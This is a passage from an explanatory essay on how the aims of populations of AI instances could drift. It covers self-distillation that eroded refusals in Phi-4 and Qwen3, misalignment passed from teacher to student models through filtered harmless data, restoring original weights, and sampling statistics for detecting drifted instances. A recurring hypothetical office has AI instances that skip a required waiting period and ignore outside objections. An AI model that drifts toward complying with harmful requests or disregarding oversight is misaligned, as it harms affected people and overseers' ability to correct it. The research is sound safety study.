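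The effect also depends on which requests the model trains on. In early trials, recursive self-distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, though the team gives no figures. They later found harmless prompts that did, but only by searching for them deliberately. Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones protected the models only partly. When 5 of the 20 requests were harmful, off-policy training still raised compliance to 90% in Phi-4 and 72% in Qwen3. On-policy training with the same mixture raised Phi-4's compliance to 75% but lowered Qwen3's from 31% to 14%.

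If the same holds for larger systems, an office that distilled only its routine contracts might be fairly safe from this failure, but one that distilled its whole record, including improper requests it had rightly refused, would be closer to the dangerous case.

Feedback from people would vary more than a single fixed word, so the team also tried simulated users. A frozen model with 8 billion weights played either an enthusiastic learner or a person who values practical help. It was instructed to accept refusals, and early on it praised Qwen3 for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training. In the on-policy version, the simulated users had to respond positively to whatever they read, so they would also have praised unsafe answers once they appeared. Real users who objected might slow this rise.

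Larger models were more vulnerable. The team ran the off-policy test with "Excellent" on six sizes of Qwen3, and the change in compliance increased steadily with size, from a slight fall in the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to a rise of 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Small models comply more often to begin with, so their compliance has less room to rise. But the researchers also think that larger models respond more strongly to context, which gives distillation more to copy. Nobody has run the test on a frontier model.

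Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions hardly changed, so a population that checked only whether its model still worked well would miss the problem. However, the benchmarks that revealed it measure refusal, not aims. In the procurement office, instances that refuse less might approve whatever a minister asks for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even if a population read everything its model trains on and removed anything that looked harmful, the model could still pick up harmful traits through subliminal learning. This is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recount their results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). A student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written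 by a teacher model that loved owls. Students also became misaligned when they trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, although the researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of the trait.

Askin and colleagues asked whether misalignment could pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. They fine-tuned a copy of an ordinary assistant on narrow bad examples, such as bad medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The student was a fresh copy of the same assistant. Both models then worked with harmless prompts on many topics, under three kinds of training:

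- In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers.
- In off-policy distillation, it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token the student had written.

The on-policy loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\left[\sum_i \log \pi_s(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - \log \pi_T(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right]$$

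where $\pi_s$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Training lowers the student's probability for tokens that the teacher finds less likely than the student does, and raises it for tokens that the teacher finds more likely.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned but coherent answers to test questions afterwards. The original assistant gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

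| Training method | With harmless prompts on many topics | With mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Misalignment transferred more strongly through on-policy distillation than through ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the effect came from small changes in probability across harmless text, rather than from the student occasionally writing something bad and the teacher's scores rewarding it. When the researchers filtered out misaligned answers before the student could learn from them, keeping 80% to 85% of the answers, the student ended up as misaligned as it had without the filter.

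Students trained on mathematics problems picked up much less of the teacher's character, even though they saw about six times as many examples. But they still gave misaligned answers about four times as often as the original assistant.

To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, the researchers also trained students on answers written by a model other than the teacher. They made one copy of Qwen3-14B misaligned on medical tutoring and another on sports summaries. Students taught by the medical model gave misaligned answers just over half the time in a set of tests, whichever model had written the training text. With the sports model as teacher, the rate was 13% with the medical text and 16% with the sports text. The teacher mostly determined the student's behavior, while the choice of prompts affected how much of the teacher's behavior the student picked up.

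This matters for context distillation because the teacher is the current model, influenced by its notes. If the notes in the procurement office had made instances contemptuous of outside objections, distilling their answers about office chairs might pass on some of that contempt, even though the answers would contain nothing to filter out. However, the teachers in Askin's study had become misaligned through training, and a teacher that has only read bad notes might pass on less.

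Aligned teachers can also pass on their alignment. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students under aligned teachers on harmless prompts. All three methods brought the students close to the original assistant's level of alignment, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. This difference may be because the original models had received extensive safety training. A population that kept its original model and occasionally used it as a teacher would therefore have a strong way to correct drift in its character.

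### Keeping the original weights

The ratchet depends on each round starting from the last one, so a population could prevent it by always starting from the original weights. Zheng and colleagues do this with separate adapters. They leave the base model unchanged and distil each document into its own adapter, always with the base model as the teacher. When a question arrives, software finds the adapters whose documents are most similar to the question, lets each produce a single token, and uses these trials to choose the most promising one. If the chosen adapter's first token is too uncertain, the software switches the adapter off and the base model answers alone.

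Adapters store what the model has learned in weights, but they are almost as easy to remove as a file of notes. Deleting an adapter removes its influence, and deleting all of them restores the original model. No adapter builds on another, so ten years of adapters wouldn't shift the model ten times as far as one year's.

The method is less accurate than keeping the document in context. The 7-billion-weight model scored 85 out of 100 on one set of reading questions with the right document in its context, 47 when the software had to find the right adapter, and 22 with neither. Adapters also interfered with general knowledge, lowering the score on the common sense test from 85% to 72% when one was always active and to 79% when the software could switch it off. The switch depends on an adapter giving low-confidence answers to questions outside its subject. An adapter that had absorbed a manner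 of dealing with people might give high-confidence answers to everything and so stay on.

Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, reach a similar conclusion about starting weights from a very simple mathematical model. It ignores everything about an AI system except whether it answers or refuses. Take only hazardous requests, and let $m$ be the model's average response, from $-1$ if it always refuses to $+1$ if it always answers. Each new student begins with its own tendency $h$, and distillation pulls it toward the previous generation's answers with strength $\gamma$. If every student starts with the same $h$, their equations reduce to

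$$m_n = A + B\,m_{n-1}, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(h+\gamma) + \tanh(h-\gamma)\right], \quad B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(h+\gamma) - \tanh(h-\gamma)\right]$$

Since $B$ is between 0 and 1, each generation retains only part of the previous one's character, and the chain settles at $m^* = A/(1-B)$ wherever it begins.

With $h = -1$, an untaught student would answer 12% of hazardous requests. If $\gamma = 0.8$ and the first teacher answers all of them, the next four generations answer about 40%, 18%, 9% and 6%, and the chain settles at about 4%. A completely unsafe ancestor has almost no lasting influence, because every student starts out cautious.

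If each student instead starts as a copy of its teacher, as in self-distillation, the tendency grows without limit in whichever direction it already leaned. A model that answered 45% of hazardous requests would end up answering none, and one that answered 55% would end up answering all of them.

In intermediate chains, each student inherits the teacher's tendencies at reduced strength. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a loss of more than about 40% per generation eliminates those tendencies. The model then ends up answering half of all requests, whether harmless or hazardous, so reaching a fixed point isn't necessarily good.

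Yi and colleagues fit part of their theory to existing data on refusals, but nobody has tested its predictions about many generations. The theory also doesn't include notes or cues. It predicts that self-distillation would make a model that starts at 26% compliance safer, but Phi-4 started at 26% and reached 94% with "Excellent". The theory is therefore better evidence that returning to the same starting weights helps than of how context distillation behaves without that safeguard. In the model of drift described earlier, returning to those weights corresponds to a strong pull back.

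### Whether a population needs to change its weights

A population could avoid all these risks by never writing its experience into weights, provided that notes let it learn enough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that notes could support what he calls open-ended continual learning. He means something like what humans have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, without outside help. He thinks language models probably can't do this at all, but that if they can, they will need continual weight updates.

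His reason is that language models handle large bodies of interconnected ideas poorly when those ideas are unlike anything in their original training data. A population that learned only through text would eventually have to hold centuries of new science in its context and none of it in its weights. He expects this to fail. Genewein and colleagues' account, which treats prompts as evidence, also implies that models will have trouble with tasks far from anything in training.

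Byrnes thinks weight updates would then come to dominate. Each new field would add training data, until the original human text was a negligible share of what the model had learned from. Learning from the new data would also require some test of success to stay on track. In his view, that test would act as the model's objective, and the model would lose the decency it had absorbed from human writing as it pursued the objective more ruthlessly.

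Another participant in the same discussion agreed that weight updates are probably necessary but doubted that ruthlessness would follow. The participant argued that regular character training could keep pace with the new data. People interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and a model that checked its own learning against its existing character might do the same. In context distillation, the current model writes or scores the training answers, so its existing character does shape the learning. But Phi-4 and Qwen3 also learned from their own answers, which were safe at the start, and they lost their tendency to refuse.

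*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) disagrees with Byrnes, arguing that continual learning doesn't strictly require constant weight updates. On this view, an agent can learn through its memory if it does more than look things up in it. The agent records what happened, condenses it into facts and procedures, revises them when they conflict, and uses the results of its work to improve how it manages the memory. The base model stays unchanged, and the memory can grow without a larger model.

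The same paper warns that repeated weight updates can turn passing feedback and the model's own mistakes into lasting behaviour. But it admits that a useful old record in external memory can become unreachable when newer ones outrank it in searches, and that current agents don't reliably combine searching, updating and selective forgetting. Its curves for how performance would grow with a larger memory are theoretical illustrations. It counts updated weights as one form of memory and suggests using them for stable, well-tested skills, so its disagreement with Byrnes is partly about how often weights must change.

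The most direct comparison comes from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods, mostly on the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3. Two changed only text that the model read, either a system prompt or a playbook of advice. The others trained the weights in various ways or compressed information into small additions to the model. The researchers ran each method on a series of tasks in a fixed order to see what the model learned and what it lost.

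- **Unrelated subjects.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. Rewriting the system prompt produced a large gain in finance that almost disappeared after biology. Self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three.
- **Changing facts.** The model had to take in monthly changes to Wikipedia. The rewritten system prompt learned the changed facts best but damaged the model's answers about facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation damaged these more, roughly halving the score. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, picked up some of the changes without the same loss.
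- **Weak signals over years.** The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise. Both text methods did poorly on later years. Self-distillation reached about 62% on them, compared with about 50% before training.
- **Chains of office tasks.** Agents worked in an email program where each step depended on the one before. A playbook raised the success of a model with 32 billion weights on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40%. Both did poorly on ten-step chains.

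The researchers conclude that text alone is not enough in most of these settings, and they warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking of methods. The main tests used one small model, which may make poor use of written advice. Both text methods carried forward a single prompt or playbook, while a population would have a searchable archive. In the chains of office tasks, the setting most like the procurement office, text helped at every chain length the researchers tried.

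These tests cover only a few tasks in subjects that people already understand well, so they can't show whether notes would be enough for the centuries of new science Byrnes has in mind. They do suggest that learning through weights has practical advantages even at small scale. The study's self-distillation method is also the risky kind, because each stage uses the previous stage's model as its teacher.

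Whether a population would accept the loss of learning depends on what it wants and whom it competes with. If it only had to run ministries with existing knowledge, notes might be enough. A population with no rivals could accept learning slowly, but frozen weights would hold back one that feared another power or wanted rapid scientific progress. It might compromise by training specialist models for science and keeping a frozen model in charge of decisions. The frozen model would then have to rely on advice it was less and less able to check, from specialists whose characters could drift.

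## Genes and culture as a comparison

Humans have lived for a long time with something like frozen weights and a growing memory. Over the past few thousand years, people have passed on laws, skills and values by teaching, while their genes have changed rather little. That makes human history tempting evidence about an AI population that freezes its weights and learns only from its notes. The argument would run in three steps:

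1. Weights stand to memory as genes stand to culture.
2. Genes limit how far culture can go.
3. So weights limit how far a population's aims can drift.

How reassuring this is depends on how tightly genes limit culture, and on whether weights are enough like genes.

### Wilson's leash

The biologist Edward O. Wilson, who founded sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, made the strong claim about genes. He wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He added that the leash is very long, but that values will inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind* quotes the passage as a bold but somewhat loose metaphor.

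Wilson and the biomathematician Charles Lumsden tried to make the idea precise in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981), which Lerdau (2022) describes as the more formal of the two books. They divided culture into units called culturgens, such as a tool or a marriage rule, and used methods from population genetics to track how they spread. In their theory, genes act through inherited biases in perception and learning, which make people more likely to adopt one culturgen than another.

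A bias of this kind can shape a society even when people are free to choose any custom. If each year 2% of the people who follow custom A switch to custom B, while 6% of those who follow B switch to A, the society settles with 75% of people following A.

Natural selection can also limit culture more directly. If a people's values lead them to have few surviving children, few descendants will be left to hold those values. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, grew to several thousand members in 19th-century America by winning converts, and have since dwindled to a handful.

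Frozen weights resemble genes only in biasing how each instance reads its notes, much as inherited biases affect what people learn. Selection changes which genes the next generation has, but frozen weights don't change. If a population's notes came to recommend something ruinous, the next instance would still start from the same weights and read the same notes. The population would dwindle as the Shakers did only if its new aims stopped it from running more copies.

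Sociobiology met fierce resistance, some of it political. Lerdau thinks that the noisier attacks drew attention away from serious scientific objections.

### Culture as a second line of inheritance

In 1963 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky went to the opposite extreme, writing that human genes had in a sense "surrendered their primacy" to culture (quoted in *Against Sociobiology*, First Things).

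Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson took a position between the two in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Their approach, dual inheritance theory, treats genes and culture as two lines of inheritance that affect each other. People get their genes from two parents but their culture from many others, including teachers, leaders and friends. A custom spreads when people imitate it, so it doesn't have to help its followers have children. A teacher who puts work before family and has no children can still pass that preference to hundreds of pupils. Once a custom is common, people can keep it going by copying the majority and punishing those who deviate, even if it harms them.

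Those who think genes keep culture on a short leash reply that natural selection produced the capacity for culture, and would have weakened or removed it if culture tended to reduce the number of surviving offspring. They conclude that culture should mostly serve reproduction. Boyd and Richerson called this the argument from natural origins. Rogers (1988) tested it in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with a mathematical model of an imaginary animal, the snerdwump.

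Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. In each generation, the environment is reset at random with probability $u$. Some snerdwumps learn the right behaviour for themselves, which reduces its benefit by a share $c$. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which reduces the benefit by a smaller share $s$ but may give them outdated information. Copying is the better strategy when it is rare, because most of the animals they could copy have checked the environment themselves. Its advantage shrinks as it spreads, and selection leads to a mixture in which both strategies do equally well.

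Rogers then measured how closely behaviour matches what selection would favour if there were no culture. When copying is worthwhile enough to evolve at all, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{1-c}{(1-u)(1-s)}$$

A value of 1 means a very short leash, and a value near 0 means selection hardly constrains what the animals do. The table shows the values Rogers used for a graph, along with invented values for two of his human examples.

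| Case | Cost of finding out ($c$) | Cost of copying ($s$) | Chance of a reset ($u$) | Correlation ($r$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing which foods to gather | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Rogers' graph | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Learning to hunt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A purely genetic theory would explain a share $r^2$ of the variation in behaviour, which is about 95% for the food and 1% for the hunting. The correlation is always above zero in this model, so the limit is real, but it can be too weak to matter. Rogers concluded that neither side can win by appealing to general facts about evolution. The model also undermines the argument from natural origins in another way, because the final mixture of snerdwumps is no better off on average than a population without copying.

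Rogers warned that the model is a poor guide to social behaviour, where the best thing to do depends on what others are doing. The model also leaves out people's tendency to copy successful people and to improve on what they copy.

Still, instances in the procurement office face a similar choice. An instance can judge a contract afresh, which gives its own dispositions the most influence, or it can copy the practice recorded in the file. If fresh judgement takes a lot of computing and copying takes almost none, most instances will probably copy. The office might then go on skipping the two-day wait long after people had started to read the notices. How far the weights limit drift would depend partly on how often instances judged contracts afresh.

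### How far cultures have moved apart

Researchers compare cultures and genes on one scale using a statistic called $F_{ST}$. It is the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups instead of within them:

$$F_{ST} = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* illustrates $F_{ST}$ with eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown eyes, all the variation is between the groups and $F_{ST}$ is 1. If both have the same mix of eye colours, it is 0. The calculation works equally well with survey answers in place of genes.

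Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared neighbouring countries using the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. The average cultural $F_{ST}$ was 0.080, roughly ten times the genetic value. According to a passage quoted by Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, they thought their figures probably understated the cultural variation.

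In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew applied the same measure to societies without strong states. They asked members of four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 social norms, including rules on raiding and punishment. Cultural $F_{ST}$ between the four peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. For comparison, Handley and Mathew cite a genetic study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest $F_{ST}$ was 0.002.

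These numbers are easier to grasp as a disagreement between two groups of equal size over one yes-or-no question.

| $F_{ST}$ | Where it comes from | A split that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.215 | Largest cultural value between the Kenyan peoples | 73% say yes in one group, 27% in the other |
| 0.080 | Average cultural value between neighbouring countries | 64% and 36% |
| 0.002 | Largest genetic value in the Congolese study | 52% and 48% |

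The cultural differences affected how people treated outsiders. Handley and Mathew described situations in which one person could help or harm another, and asked whether the person should cooperate. When cultural $F_{ST}$ between the two people's groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance of a cooperative answer almost halved. One exception was the Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, who were more willing to cooperate with the stronger Samburu than with another Rendille clan.

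Bell and colleagues asked whether competition between groups could have made people cooperative. In the standard model, a norm that disadvantages its followers can spread this way if the benefit to the group is at least $(1-F_{ST})/F_{ST}$ times the disadvantage, where $F_{ST}$ is the share of variation that lies between groups. At a cultural $F_{ST}$ of 0.080, the benefit must be at least 11.5 times the disadvantage. At a tenth of that value, it must be at least 124 times, which few traits could meet. Competition between groups can therefore support self-sacrificing norms through culture that it probably couldn't support through genes.

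Migration helps explain the gap. A few migrants each generation are enough to keep two neighbouring groups genetically similar, but the migrants or their children often adopt local customs. In Scientific American's *Genes Mix Faster Than Folk Tales*, the biologist Mark Pagel, commenting on a study of European folk tales, said that cultures can absorb genetic immigrants without absorbing their culture.

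Wilson's leash should be shortest where a custom directly affects reproduction. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* compared choices about health and having children on either side of the border between the French- and German-speaking parts of Switzerland. The people there seem to be almost identical genetically and have plenty of contact with one another, but the study found lasting cultural differences in these choices.

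Cultures also change faster than genes could. In *Product-Based Cultural Change* (2009), Maystre, Olivier and colleagues measured cultural distances between pairs of countries and how much they changed in ten years. The typical change was almost a third as large as the typical difference between two pairs' distances. Some of that change is probably sampling error in the surveys, but ten years is far too short for genetic change to account for the rest.

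Institutions can diverge even more sharply than survey answers. Korea was one country until 1945. Within a lifetime, the South became a democracy and the North became one of the most repressive states in the world, with no genetic difference that could explain the split. Foreign armies had a large part in this, so the case is weak evidence of how often such splits happen on their own.

Some evidence does link genetic differences to cultural differences between societies. Marcus and Cetin (2023), in *Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies*, combined 75 studies of a gene that affects the brain's use of serotonin. Across 53 countries, after controls for environmental influences, two variable stretches of the gene accounted for 23.6% of the variation in monumentalism, which is roughly how much a society prizes pride and an unchanging self. They accounted for none of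 the variation in individualism. Neighbouring countries often share both ancestry and history, so this kind of correlation is hard to interpret.

$F_{ST}$ has a more serious limitation as a measure of the leash. It compares existing cultures, so it can't detect anything they all share. If genes confined every society to a small part of the range of possible cultures, a survey could still find large differences within that part. The evidence therefore shows that genes leave culture a lot of room to vary, but it doesn't show the limits.

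### When culture changes the genes

Over longer periods, culture can also change genes. The best-known case is adults' ability to digest milk. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. When some human groups began to keep herds, adults who could still digest milk had an extra source of food and left more descendants. A review of *Does Altruism Exist?* notes that the ability arose through different genes in different groups. Herding came first, and it gave an advantage to genes that had been of little use before.

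Chudek and Henrich argue that culture has shaped both brains and bodies in this way, along paths not open to less cultural species. *The Big Man Mechanism* (2015), by Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, models how this might affect character. If people tend to copy those with prestige, cooperation can spread through imitation, which can then favour genes that make prestigious people more generous. Such models are plausible, but the well-established cases of culture changing genes involve simple traits such as digestion and resistance to malaria. The evidence that culture has changed genes affecting behaviour is much weaker.

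A habit that animals must at first learn can also become partly innate. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive, and selection favours those that learn it faster or with fewer mistakes. If the behaviour stays useful for long enough, later generations may hardly need to learn it.

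The biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated a related process, genetic assimilation, in fruit flies in the 1950s. He heated the flies early in their development, and some grew wings that lacked a small vein. He bred only from those and repeated the procedure with their offspring. After fewer than twenty generations, some flies lacked the vein without having been heated. The heat had exposed existing genetic differences rather than changing the flies' genes, and selective breeding concentrated those differences until the trait appeared without heat.

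Context distillation has a similar result, because a response that once depended on the notes becomes the default. The benefit can also be similar, since an animal born with a behavior avoids the time and risk of learning it, and a population with a lesson in its weights avoids using computing power to read a long file.

Learned behaviour reaches genes and weights by very different routes, though. Nothing a herder learns changes the genes he passes on. Natural selection requires a useful mutation to appear and its carriers to have more children. Distillation copies the learned behaviour directly into the weights, which is closer to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

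Genes can spread much more slowly than a model's weights can change. Suppose a helpful gene variant starts out as one copy in ten thousand, and each copy leaves 5% more descendants than the alternative. The variant would take about 189 generations, or some 5,500 years, to reach half the population. By comparison, Phi-4 lost most of its refusals in 80 small updates.

Humans did not choose to evolve the ability to digest milk as adults, whereas an AI population would choose what to write into its weights and when. It could test each new model and reject those that had changed for the worse. It could also deliberately write its current convictions into its successors, which no government has been able to do with its citizens' genes. But the Phi-4 result shows that choosing the training data is not the same as choosing what the model learns from it.

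### Where weights are unlike genes

Genes differ from person to person, but the copies in a population share the same weights. In one way this makes the human evidence more relevant, because genes may play some part in a cultural difference between two peoples, while copies of the same model in two offices can differ only through what they have read and through chance. But genetic variety also means that people respond differently to the same propaganda, and some refuse to go along. Copies lack that variety, so a text that wins over one will probably win over most of the others.

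Weights also contain far more than genes do. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) write that genetic evolution gave humans the capacity for a vast culture, through larger brains that made language, tools and planning possible. The genes don't contain the languages or the plans, and they are too small to hold much of a culture. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 6 billion bits, and most of it probably has nothing to do with behaviour. The 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 112 billion bits, and training has filled it with languages, laws and history.

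A new instance is therefore more like an educated adult who has lost all memory of last week than like a newborn. The closer human comparison might be how much adults change when their surroundings change. The ten-year shifts that Maystre and colleagues measured are relevant because most adults alive at the end of a decade were already adults at its start.

Because a model starts with a formed character, the aims of an AI population could drift less than those of a human society. A fresh instance can find a cruel note repugnant, whereas a child raised in a cruel society has less to compare it with. But the same weights also contain detailed accounts of how tyrants ruled, including how a secret police works. A short text might therefore draw out behaviour that human societies took generations to develop.

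A population can also restore its old weights exactly, which no one can do with the genes of a whole people. This is probably the largest advantage of weights over genes as an anchor, and it makes permanent, one-way drift in the weights avoidable, unlike genetic change. Restoring the weights while keeping the notes might achieve much less. A baby with the genes of someone born 10,000 years ago would presumably grow up with the values of the people who raised it, even if it couldn't digest much milk as an adult. Tallam's agent, which kept its memories, likewise kept much of its decisive style.

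### Room inside the limit

The comparison supports only a weak form of the claim that fixed weights limit drift. Genes do limit culture, and even in Rogers' simple model the limit never vanishes. Yet people with nearly the same genes have lived under slavery and abolished it, and have organised themselves as empires, monasteries and democracies. Wilson could be right that genes hold culture on a leash, but the leash would have to be long enough to allow all of these.

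By analogy, a population with frozen weights would always stay inside its reachable set, but that set could include aims as different as those of the two Koreas. The comparison can't show how far aims would actually drift, because weights differ from genes. A model's formed character might keep it closer to its starting aims than genes keep people, while its knowledge of every past tyranny might let it move faster. The population could also improve without any change to its weights, just as people abolished slavery without genetic change.

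## Measuring drift in a population and in a single instance

An inspector who wants to know how far the procurement office has drifted could interview one instance at length or put a few questions to thousands of them, and the two methods could give very different answers. One instance may have read an unusual series of notes and drifted far while the others did not. Or all the instances may have drifted together by an amount too small to notice in any single interview.

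In this example, each instance has a score for how readily it disregards outside objections. The average at release is zero, and one unit is the typical spread between instances (one standard deviation). The table shows invented changes in a population of 10,000, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Instances that score above 4 ignore nearly every objection.

| What happens | Mean | Spread | Expected number of instances above 4 |
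| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Every instance moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Instances become more varied | 0 | 1.5 | 38 |
| Ten instances move by 10 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 10 |

An inspector who tracked only the mean would see a problem when every instance moved by 0.5, but would miss the 38 extreme instances in the more varied population and the ten that moved a long way on their own.

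Agreement between instances can also change while everything else stays the same. Suppose each of 100 offices skips the two-day wait on 1% of days. If they act independently, about one office skips it on a typical day, and a supplier who objects can go to another office. If they all skip it on the same days, no office waits on 1% of days. An inspector who watched one office for a year would count about four skipped days in either case.

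The mean can move without any instance changing. For example, if half the instances are lenient and half are strict, tripling the number of lenient ones makes the mean more lenient.

### How separate drifts combine

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one instance's drift, and let $r$ be the correlation between the drifts of any two instances. The drift of instance $i$ is then the sum of a part that all instances share and a part of its own:

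$$d_i = s\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_i\right)$$

Here $Z$ and the $E_i$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Averaging over $N$ instances leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the private part by $N$. The variance of the population's mean is therefore

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

The table applies this to 10,000 instances with $s = 1$. The last column gives the number of fully independent instances whose average would be equally unpredictable.

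| Correlation $r$ | Spread of the population's mean | Spread between instances | Equivalent number of independent instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice inside the office, because the instances would still differ from one another almost as much as independent ones do. But the population's average would be as unpredictable as the average of ten independent instances. Running a million more copies wouldn't make it more predictable, because the variation they share doesn't average out.

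If the correlation is 1, all instances agree, so comparing them with each other would reveal no drift. The inspector would need to compare them with something outside the current population, such as a fresh instance that runs on the original weights and has read none of the notes.

The formula describes only the unpredictable part of drift. An influence that affects every instance in the same way shifts the mean even when $r$ is zero. In Zhao and colleagues' study, memories of harmless tasks had this kind of effect, so instances with completely separate memories might still all become less cautious.

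### What makes instances drift together

If each instance keeps private notes, the correlation between the instances' drift stays low, except when an event such as a war or a new law reaches all of them at once.

Shared memory raises the correlation more when more of each instance's drift comes from the common file. Suppose the file contributes a random shift with a standard deviation of 1 and private experience contributes one with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is the shared fraction of the variance, $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. So a shared shift with a third of the standard deviation of the private one is enough to produce the 0.1 case in the table.

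Drift from a shared weight update has a correlation of 1 across instances. Each instance's private notes lower the correlation of total drift, but if every instance runs the same trained model, the population still provides only one independent sample of drift from weight updates.

Conversation can also make instances more alike. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studied this with the naming game, in which agents repeatedly name the same thing. At each step one agent says a label and another adds it to its memory. The labels are neutral and no agent gets a reward for agreeing, but populations of 24 GPT-4o agents with three labels still came to agree, on different labels in different runs. An arbitrary early choice becomes evidence for the next agent, and the evidence builds up.

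In Tanaka's mathematical model of the game, each agent has a probability for each of $K$ labels, and a listener moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward what it hears. Agreement is measured by $U$, the sum of the squares of the population's average probabilities, which is $1/K$ when all labels are equally likely and 1 when everyone uses the same one. Starting from perfect balance, one conversation raises $U$ on average by

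$$\frac{\alpha^2}{mN^2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of labels in each message. One conversation moves one listener out of $N$, so it shifts the population's average by an amount proportional to $1/N$, and $U$ depends on the square of that shift. The time to reach agreement should grow as $N^2$. Experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to both predictions. A population ten times as large would need about a hundred times as many conversations, or ten times as many per agent.

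Size also affects which label wins. Suppose speakers lean slightly toward one of two labels, with a bias of strength $h$. The chance that this label wins is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{mNh}{\alpha}$$

With invented values of $h = 0.005$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, the favoured label wins 52% of the time among 8 agents and 99.97% of the time among 800. Tanaka saw the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

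If practices spread as these labels do, small groups of instances would drift by chance, while a very large population would mostly follow any slight leanings in its weights. In such a population, a slight preference for speed might be enough, almost every time, to make skipping the two-day wait universal, even if no instance ever argued for it. In Mallen's account, by contrast, values spread through persuasive notes.

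Applying this result to AI instances in a government is a long extrapolation. The labels had no moral content, the agents met at random, and the largest population had 800 members. A government has ranks and departments, and its instances would have reasons to prefer one practice to another.

### Finding rare cases

If one instance in a thousand has drifted badly, a sample of $n$ independent instances includes at least one of them with probability

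$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^n$$

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 instances. A sample of 100 would miss them all about nine times in ten.

Even 3,000 conversations may be too few. If a drifted instance behaves badly in only one conversation in ten, the inspector needs about 30,000. If the drift comes from a file shared within one office, her chance of finding it depends on how many offices she visits. Suppose one of 1,000 offices has the file and each office has ten instances. Interviewing every instance in 100 offices takes 1,000 interviews and has only a 10% chance of including the affected office.

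False alarms make rare cases harder to identify. Among 3,000 instances, the inspector can expect about three that have drifted badly. If her test wrongly flags 1% of the others, she will also have about 30 false alarms.

She would also have to question each instance more than once. Suppose she asks 1,000 instances one question each and 50 give a bad answer. Every instance might answer badly 5% of the time, or 5% of the instances might always answer badly. Asking every instance again would help her tell which is true, because only two or three should answer badly twice in the first case, and all 50 should in the second. The office needs to know this before it acts, since deleting the notes of those 50 instances would achieve little if every instance had the same small fault.

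### What researchers have seen in groups of agents

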